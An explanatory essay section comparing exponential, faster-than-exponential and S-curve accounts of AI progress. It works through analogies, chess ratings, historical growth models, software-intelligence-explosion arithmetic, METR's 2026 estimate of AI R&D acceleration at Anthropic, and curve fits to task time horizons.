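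The analogy is weakest once the lake is full, because the water leaves out software. Kotak, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, notes that 2025 has passed and calculates that machine intelligence will exceed humanity's by an order of magnitude within six years. Six years is four doublings at Drum's pace, which would increase the water sixteenfold, but the water measures only computing power. Drum seems to have allowed for a gap between the lake filling and a robot paradise, since The Daily Beast gives his date for the latter as 2040, fifteen years after the lake fills. When he introduced the article in Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), he expected economists to roll their eyes at his "rather casual use" of trend statistics.

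### Early 2020

The coronavirus comparison has an advantage over the pond and the lake because it uses a real event. Julian Schrittwieser applied it to AI in 2025, as the previous section described. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, made it famous in February 2026 with *Something big is happening in AI*. Shumer (2026) asks readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric, and how the world changed within about three weeks. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase.

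Fortune's abridged version of Matt Shumer's essay relies mainly on his experience at work. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding and correcting the AI as it wrote software. Now he describes what he wants, leaves for four hours and returns to finished work. According to the blog post *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*, his longer original also cites METR's estimate that time horizons double every seven months.

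*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares AI progress to the early pandemic in terms of doubling. News reports early in the pandemic advised calm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. If infections double every three days, roughly the pace in many Western countries in March 2020, they double seven times in three weeks, and 300 cases become about 38,000. METR's time horizon takes just over four years to double seven times. Both grow exponentially, but someone who expected AI to progress at the pandemic's pace would overestimate its speed by a factor of about 70.

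Virus cases also had a built-in mechanism for doubling. Each infected person infects others, just as each lily produces more lilies. A time horizon has no such mechanism. It has doubled because companies have kept spending more and researchers have kept finding improvements, and either could slow down.

The Covid epidemic eventually stopped doubling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses total cases in an epidemic as the classic example of an S-curve, because the virus runs out of people to infect. Some outbreaks end far sooner, as with SARS, a related disease that also spread quickly in early 2003 before health authorities stopped it after about 8,000 cases. People remember February 2020 because that outbreak kept growing, which makes it a biased example to use as evidence that early doublings continue.

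Critics of Shumer mostly made a different objection. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argues that Covid was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing rules and organisational inertia before it changes anything. This is a fair criticism of the analogy's three-week timescale, but Shumer partly accepts it. He writes that the ability to disrupt work could exist by the end of 2026 but would take some time to "ripple through the economy", a delay with no counterpart in the Covid comparison. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, writes that people in the technology industry saw the pandemic coming because they were used to exponential curves, whereas the usual lesson drawn from Covid is that people fail to see exponential growth coming.

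### Horses and chess players

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, offered an analogy that does not assume fast doubling. His December 2025 essay *Horses* argues that machines improve steadily but catch up with their rivals suddenly. Engines improved by about 20% a decade and chess programs by about 50 rating points a year, yet engines overtook horses, and chess programs overtook grandmasters, each in a short span.

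The chess case can be worked out exactly, because the Elo system, which rates chess players, links ratings to results. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A player who scores 90% is 400 · log₁₀ 9 ≈ 382 points ahead, and one who scores 10% is 382 points behind. A program must therefore gain about 763 points to go from losing 90% to winning 90%. At 50 points a year that takes 15 years. Jones gives ten, which would need 76 points a year.

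| Years before or after drawing level | Rating gap | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 before | −250 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 after | +500 | 95% |

Ten years at Jones's rate raise a program's expected score from 19% to 81%, so a weaker version of his point holds. Garry Kasparov's experience fits it. He lost narrowly to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, by 3½ games to 2½. At 50 points a year, the best machine of 1992 would have been about 250 points behind him, with an expected score of 19%. His scorn for computer chess that year was reasonable given the machines he knew, but it was a poor forecast. A straight line through the ratings would have given roughly the right date, so linear thinking doesn't explain the error.

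The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, according to AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in technological progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a linear trend to the rating of the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year, and finds no jump worth ten years or more of normal progress. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008, when a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, arrived and the association moved to faster computers. The faster computers raised the average program on the list by 120 points. Other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large rise, so better software accounts for part of the jump.

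This supports Jones's point about steadiness, although the Swedish list pits programs against each other and so does not measure their distance from human players. It gives less support to the word "sudden", because a 15-year swing takes up nearly half of the 34-year record.

Steady gains in chess ratings also involve doubling. A gain of 120 points doubles a program's odds, the ratio of its expected score to its opponent's. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years. Its expected score follows the same S-curve as the crowded pond. The score changes fastest when the program is about as good as its opponent, so steady progress looks abrupt to the opponent.

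The replacement of horses is harder to explain this way. At 20% a decade, an engine's efficiency doubles only every 38 years. If efficiency alone decided when owners replaced their horses, an owner who required 20% more efficiency than another would switch ten years later. For nearly all owners to switch within twenty years, the efficiencies they required would have to lie within a factor of 1.44 of each other, which is hard to believe of farmers, hauliers and cab drivers across a country. In fact, engines took over pumping in mines and long-distance transport generations before they replaced horses on farms, and the early railways created extra work for horses carrying goods to and from stations.

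Several other things changed at about the time horse numbers fell. Mass production made engines cheaper, and the price of Ford's Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. Paved roads let cars and lorries go where horses had gone. From the 1920s, farmers could buy tractors light and narrow enough to work between rows of crops, and tractors, unlike horses, need no feed when idle. A steady series for engine efficiency leaves out all of these changes. The price alone fell much faster than 20% a decade, so the horse may be an example of several quick changes happening together rather than one slow change passing a threshold.

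Jones's third series is spending on AI, which fits the analogy least well. In the Hacker News discussion of *Horses*, a reader, barbazoo, objected that engine efficiency, chess ratings and AI capital expenditure are not the same sort of thing. That seems right, because efficiency and ratings measure what a machine can do, while spending measures what people put into building it. A company can double its budget without getting a machine any closer to replacing anyone.

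## The case that growth will be faster than exponential

Unlike steam engines or chess programs, current AI systems help to build their successors, so some forecasters think that a constant doubling time underestimates future progress. If each improvement makes the next one quicker, doubling times shrink and growth is faster than exponential. Henry Adams and Kurzweil expected this of technology in general. The recent version of the argument has a specific mechanism, AI doing AI research, and some evidence from inside an AI company.

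### Endless doublings in 40 months

Suppose the first doubling takes time T, and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time of the one before. The first n doublings then take

T + Tq + Tq² + … + Tqⁿ⁻¹ = T · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T/(1 − q), however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes 4 months and q = 0.9, that limit is 40 months.

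| Doublings | Growth | Time at a constant 4 months each | Time if each takes 90% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 20 months | 16.4 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 40 months | 26.1 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 80 months | 35.1 months |
| 40 | about a trillion times | 160 months | 39.4 months |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the acceleration must stop before month 40. The 47th doubling would have to take less than a day. Training a model, running an experiment and building a power station all take some minimum time, which limits how short a doubling can get. If no doubling can take less than a month, this series stops accelerating in month 31, at about 16,000 times its starting level. After that it grows exponentially, but still by a factor of 4,096 a year. The argument for sudden change only requires the acceleration to last until the technology passes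 the threshold. If the threshold is a thousand times the present level, the technology reaches it 14 months sooner than under steady doubling.

Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to q. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the limit from 40 months to 80. At 0.99 the limit is 33 years, and at 1 there is no limit. Yet the second doubling takes 3.6 months if q is 0.9 and 3.8 months if q is 0.95, a difference of six days. Even after five doublings, the two series are less than two months apart.

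Not every series of shrinking doubling times has such a limit: T + T/2 + T/3 + T/4 + … grows without bound.

Growth can also accelerate without any feedback. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Its doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to four. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it rose. If both companies kept growing at those rates, the combined doubling time would approach Anthropic's 3.6 months.

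### Population and output since prehistory

The historical case for faster-than-exponential growth began with population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted about two thousand years of population estimates with the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Each doubling takes about half as long as the last, and the population becomes infinite on the date in the title. That date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula did well for decades, and in 1999 it was only about 10% too high. By 2020 it gave 27 billion people against a true figure of 7.8 billion. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s, at just over 2% a year, and then fell by more than half as families had fewer children.

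In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for faster-than-exponential growth. Twice as many people produce twice as many new ideas, and everyone can use each one. In a society near subsistence, better technology feeds more people instead of making each person richer. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size (dP/dt = kP²), which gives hyperbolic growth. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This ranking fits his theory, but with so few regions, many other explanations fit it too.

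Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology stopped working when extra output no longer led to more people. AI could restore the loop, because a company can use revenue and better software to run more AI systems that do research, without waiting for a new generation of people to grow up.

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of steps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted world output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. Another step of that size would make output double in days or weeks. In his model, growth within each era is steady, so the next step can't be predicted by extending the trend. Only two such steps have occurred, which is very little evidence for predicting a third.

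David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the smooth hyperbola and added random shocks. When the model was fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, its median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than the model implied.

All of this work depends on estimates for the distant past. Ben Garfinkel objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early population figures are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. Estimates of output for dates as early as 5000 BC generally multiply a guessed population by an assumed income near subsistence, so they are not an independent check. Without the early figures, a long period of slow growth followed by one jump at the Industrial Revolution fits the record about as well as a hyperbola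 does. The mechanism is more useful than the fitted dates, and for AI researchers it can be studied directly.

### A feedback loop in software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen once AI can do every task in AI research. It assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software.

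Its simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers then write the next 4.5 in just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so by the formula above efficiency reaches infinity after 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

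Ideas become harder to find in both versions. What matters is whether the work needed for a doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two while the workforce doubles. Forethought measures this with a returns parameter, here called R: the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. The work needed for each successive doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/R), and twice as many researchers share it, so

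q = 2^(1/R) / 2 = 2^(1/R − 1)

The table starts from a doubling time of one month.

| R | q | Second doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 41 days | never |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | never |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 25 days | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 19 days | 2.7 months |

Even in the fizzle in the top row, software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which Forethought compares, very roughly, with the pace of AI progress when it was writing. But R cannot stay above 1 indefinitely, because it must fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. Nobody knows how far that limit is above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

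To estimate R, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimates a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raises its overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers achieved the past gains while their computing power was growing. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 71% as long. The evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show whether R is above or below 1.

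A high R produces faster-than-exponential growth only when the technology supplies the labour for its own improvement. For computer hardware, Forethought cites estimates of R from 5 to 7, though it thinks these may be too high. Progress under Moore's law was still roughly exponential, because people did most of the research and their numbers did not double each time chip performance did.

### What counts as a slow takeoff

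Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure such an acceleration in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in economic history. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3%.

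"Slow" growth, which here means growth that comes with some warning, can even be hyperbolic. If each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the last, a four-year doubling comes before any one-year doubling. If each takes half as long as the last, as in von Foerster's formula, growth reaches infinity only eight years after the four-year doubling begins.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano, who expects a warning because AI will be "merely very powerful" before it is incredibly powerful. The weaker AI might raise economic growth to 50% a year, probably years before a stronger one raised it to 100%. The essay adds that most technologies combine many small inventions and work to some extent even when a few are missing.

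Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, disagreed in 2008. He argued that an AI that rewrites its own algorithms should either run out of improvements quickly or explode, because anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In Forethought's terms, R would have to equal 1. The argument is weaker than it sounds, since R only has to be near 1 for growth to look exponential for some time. If R is 1.05 and the first doubling takes one month, the growth curve takes two and a half years to reach infinity.

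Yudkowsky also argues that AI might reach a threshold where a small change produces a large jump in ability, just as humans can do far more than chimpanzees despite sharing most of their DNA. The essay replies that evolution selected for intelligence only intermittently, but it accepts that some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, do almost nothing until every part is in place. If AI research is like that, partly automating it will hardly speed it up. Christiano instead expects research to speed up well before AI can do all the work.

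### The speed-up at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was evidence of a partial speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They were still very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

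The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for a model from its results on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

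METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI still could not make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the speed-up came before full automation, as Christiano's view predicts. His definition remains untested because it concerns world output.

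Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can replot the benchmark scores, but they cannot check the 80% figure that the feedback argument depends on. Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

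The most serious objection is that something other than coding agents may have caused the faster pace. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic had no similar speedup until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) a year later, in which case each company would have sped up once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, similarly predicted that the recent fast growth in time horizons would slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

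Part of the speed-up may also be a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted well with a jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' scores alone could support a jump with no change of pace, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

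These alternatives matter because a single doubling of the pace halves the doubling time only once. If progress then continues at the new rate, it is exponential again. One year of data, with a possible jump in the middle, is too short to show whether the doubling time will keep falling.

### From a speed-up to forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

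Their forecasts had already moved to earlier dates before METR's assessment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI more valuable to a leading company than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August.

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human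 researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
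| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a deliberate slowdown.

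Several of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. The forecast dates therefore depend more on how fast AI is improving now than on feedback from automation, which matters most for what happens after those dates. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. If the overall speed-up is a factor of 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3, close to what some forecasters had expected before the assessment. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

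### What a shortage of experiments would change

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress without running more experiments. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × experiments), so doubling or tripling output with the same number of experiments takes four or nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas have been getting harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

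The same square root changes the condition for an explosion. Suppose AI labour doubles with each doubling of software while the number of experiments stays fixed. Research then speeds up by only √2 each time, so

q = 2^(1/R − 1/2)

and doubling times shrink only if R is above 2, the top of Forethought's range. But better software can also make each experiment cheaper. If it doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, the square root disappears and R again only has to exceed 1. Forethought adds that AI could learn more from small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

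A stricter bottleneck would limit the speed-up. If half of each research cycle consists of training runs and experiments that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. Forethought's answer is to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency, for example, developers could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

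Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether experiments are getting cheaper fast enough to sustain the acceleration.

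## The case that the doubling will end

Many critics of doubling-time arguments expect technology to level off as lilies do in a crowded pond. They hold that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, because growth always depends on something finite, such as electricity, money or people, or meets a physical limit. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds this an annoying reply to AI forecasts but agrees that it is "technically true". The disagreement is over where growth will level off and whether the technology will pass an important threshold first.

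### How a ceiling slows growth

The standard S-curve comes from the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who proposed it for populations in 1838. His logistic equation adds one factor to the equation for exponential growth:

dx/dt = g · x · (1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling, and x/K is the share of it already used. While that share is tiny, 1 − x/K is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate, g(1 − x/K), falls in proportion to the share used, so at 10% of the ceiling it is only a tenth lower than at the start.

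The table shows what this does to a technology that at first doubles every seven months.

| Share of the ceiling used | Growth rate, compared with the start | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 90% | 8.2 months |
| 20% | 80% | 9.9 months |
| 40% | 60% | 18 months |
| 50% | 50% | never |

A technology following a logistic curve gains the most per month at the inflection point, when it reaches 50% of its ceiling, but it can never double again. Someone who judges progress by absolute gains would see no sign that the doubling had ended.

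A ceiling far above the threshold hardly delays the technology's reaching it. If the threshold lies at a share s of the ceiling, the S-curve reaches it log₂(1/(1 − s)) doubling times later than an exponential would. For a threshold at 10% of the ceiling, the delay is 0.15 doublings, or about one month in this example. At 50% it is seven months, and at 90% it is nearly two years. If the threshold is above the ceiling, the technology never reaches it. The objection that doubling must end is therefore weak unless the critic can also say roughly at what level it will end.

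### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Two hypothetical S-curves start at 1 and at first double once per period, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
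| 16 | 985 | 8,676 | 65,536 |

After six periods the two curves are less than 6% apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. The higher curve reaches twice the lower one only after the tenth period, when the lower curve has already passed its inflection point.

Fitting a curve by computer doesn't solve this problem. In principle, three exact readings at equal intervals are enough to calculate the ceiling. On the lower curve, the readings after 0, 3 and 6 periods are 1, 7.94 and 60.2, which give the correct ceiling of 1,000. If the last reading is 5% too low, the calculated ceiling drops to 467. If it is 4% too high, the ceiling rises to about 6,000. If it is 5% too high, the fitted curve has no ceiling and grows faster than exponentially.

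Verhulst himself underestimated the limit to Belgium's population. In 1845 he calculated that it would level off at 6.6 million, and two years later he raised the figure to 9.4 million. Belgium now has nearly 12 million people.

METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons. Small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. It also points out that growth in the horizons has shown no sign of slowing. But the same uncertainty means the data can't rule out a ceiling a few doublings above the latest model.

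### Aircraft, processors and scientists

The official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, when it was set by an American SR-71 spy plane. That is 6.4 doublings in 70 years, and the record has not been broken in the 50 years since. Alexander's explanation is that engineers went through three or four generations of engine, improving each until it reached its limits and then replacing it with a better one, and stopped when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next.

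Extending the curve of top speeds seemed to work as a forecasting method for a while, but then it failed. The US Air Force's research office drew such a curve in 1953, and it implied that vehicles could reach orbital speed within about four years. Sputnik did so in 1957. In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, writing in the magazine *Analog*, extended the same kind of curve to practically unlimited speeds by 1982.

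Costs can end an exponential trend long before it reaches a physical limit. Between 1947, when the X-1 rocket plane broke the sound barrier, and 1961, when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, the highest speed at which anyone had travelled doubled about every three years. At that rate, people would have reached the speed of light in about 2006. But the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 km/h in 1969, and nobody went faster in the next fifty years. Passenger speeds stopped growing even earlier, and today's airliners cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew faster, but it burned too much fuel for most airlines.

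The doubling of processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, ended more abruptly. Intel's processors went from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3,060 in late 2002, a doubling every two years. Smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could run them faster without making the chip hotter. Then transistors became so small that they leaked current, the voltage could not fall much further, and running chips faster made them hotter. Intel had expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but it reached only 3.8. If the old trend had continued for another twenty years, chips would have reached about 3,000 gigahertz by late 2022. Intel's fastest desktop processor at that time peaked just below 6.

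Derek de Solla Price expected the growth of science to reach a limit. In *Little Science, Big Science* he noted that the number of scientists had grown by five orders of magnitude and could not grow by another two, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". Two orders of magnitude is 6.6 doublings, which would take 66 to 100 years at his doubling times of 10 to 15 years. This is the most convincing kind of argument for a limit, because Price derived the limit from the size of the population rather than from the growth curve.

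Theodore Modis, the physicist who rejected the "knee", made a similar case against Kurzweil, but without such an outside figure. He had compiled a list of 28 turning points in history, from the Big Bang to the internet, which Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the list. The exponential put the next turning point before 2010, while the S-curve put it in the 2030s, with the pace of change peaking in about 1990. Modis was right that the same list supports either curve, but that also weakens his own forecast. His peak falls at the end of the data, so it depends heavily on which recent events he counted as turning points.

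### An S-curve for AI

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that had each been the state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve, after which growth slows, would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Their curve also fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

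Those errors are differences in raw time, apparently in minutes, so they mean typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Measuring error this way gives the newest models nearly all the weight. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. A curve that gave it one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30 but would add less than 1 to the total of squared errors. A curve that missed by 10% on o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, would add about 85.

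An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which allows a rough estimate of this curve's ceiling. METR's figures, as listed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which came out on either side of the inflection point on 6 June 2025. The curve must have been at about 1 hour 43 minutes on that date, so it levels off at roughly 3.4 hours. A curve with this ceiling that also fits the 2025 models gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a millisecond or less in 2019. That is too low by a factor of more than a thousand, but it adds very little to the squared errors.

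METR had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which counts a miss by a factor of two the same for every model. This suits the data better, because the measurement errors are also multiplicative. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If that is off by up to a factor of two, the true value is between about 1 hour 10 minutes and 4½ hours. With that much uncertainty, the difference between missing by 5 minutes and missing by 18 is almost no evidence about which curve is right.

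Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call the comparison unfair because each curve was built to minimise a different error, and they note that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal attention. The subtitle of *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the stronger claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

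Their other model is more interesting because it has a reason behind it. It splits the time horizon h into two technologies that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each of b and r follows its own S-curve. The idea is that base models stopped improving quickly when making them larger became too expensive, but reasoning arrived at the same time and hid the slowdown. The fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. This model had a squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version in which both parts grew exponentially and 512 for one with flexible curves.

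The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. Although both models describe the same 15 AIs, its last inflection point comes exactly a year after the one in the single S-curve, which is roughly the instability METR had warned about.

### The measurements that came next

The single S-curve failed within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower end is well above 3.4 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the revised estimates for older models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) also explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.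 Neither change is nearly large enough to explain the difference.

The exponential forecast was also far too low. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. A doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.5 hours by February, almost the same as the S-curve's ceiling, so Opus 4.6 exceeded both forecasts by about the same margin. Under the exponential, a 12-hour model would still have arrived, but a year later than it did, while under the S-curve it would never have arrived.

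By November the gap was much wider. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Forty hours is about twelve times the S-curve's ceiling. The human times behind these figures are uncertain, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would move the ceiling by the same factor, so the ratio would not change.

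*METR Time Horizons* predicted a milder slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It had not appeared by November, though the forecast also covers the following year. At the start of 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, the same pace as a doubling time of 3.6 months.

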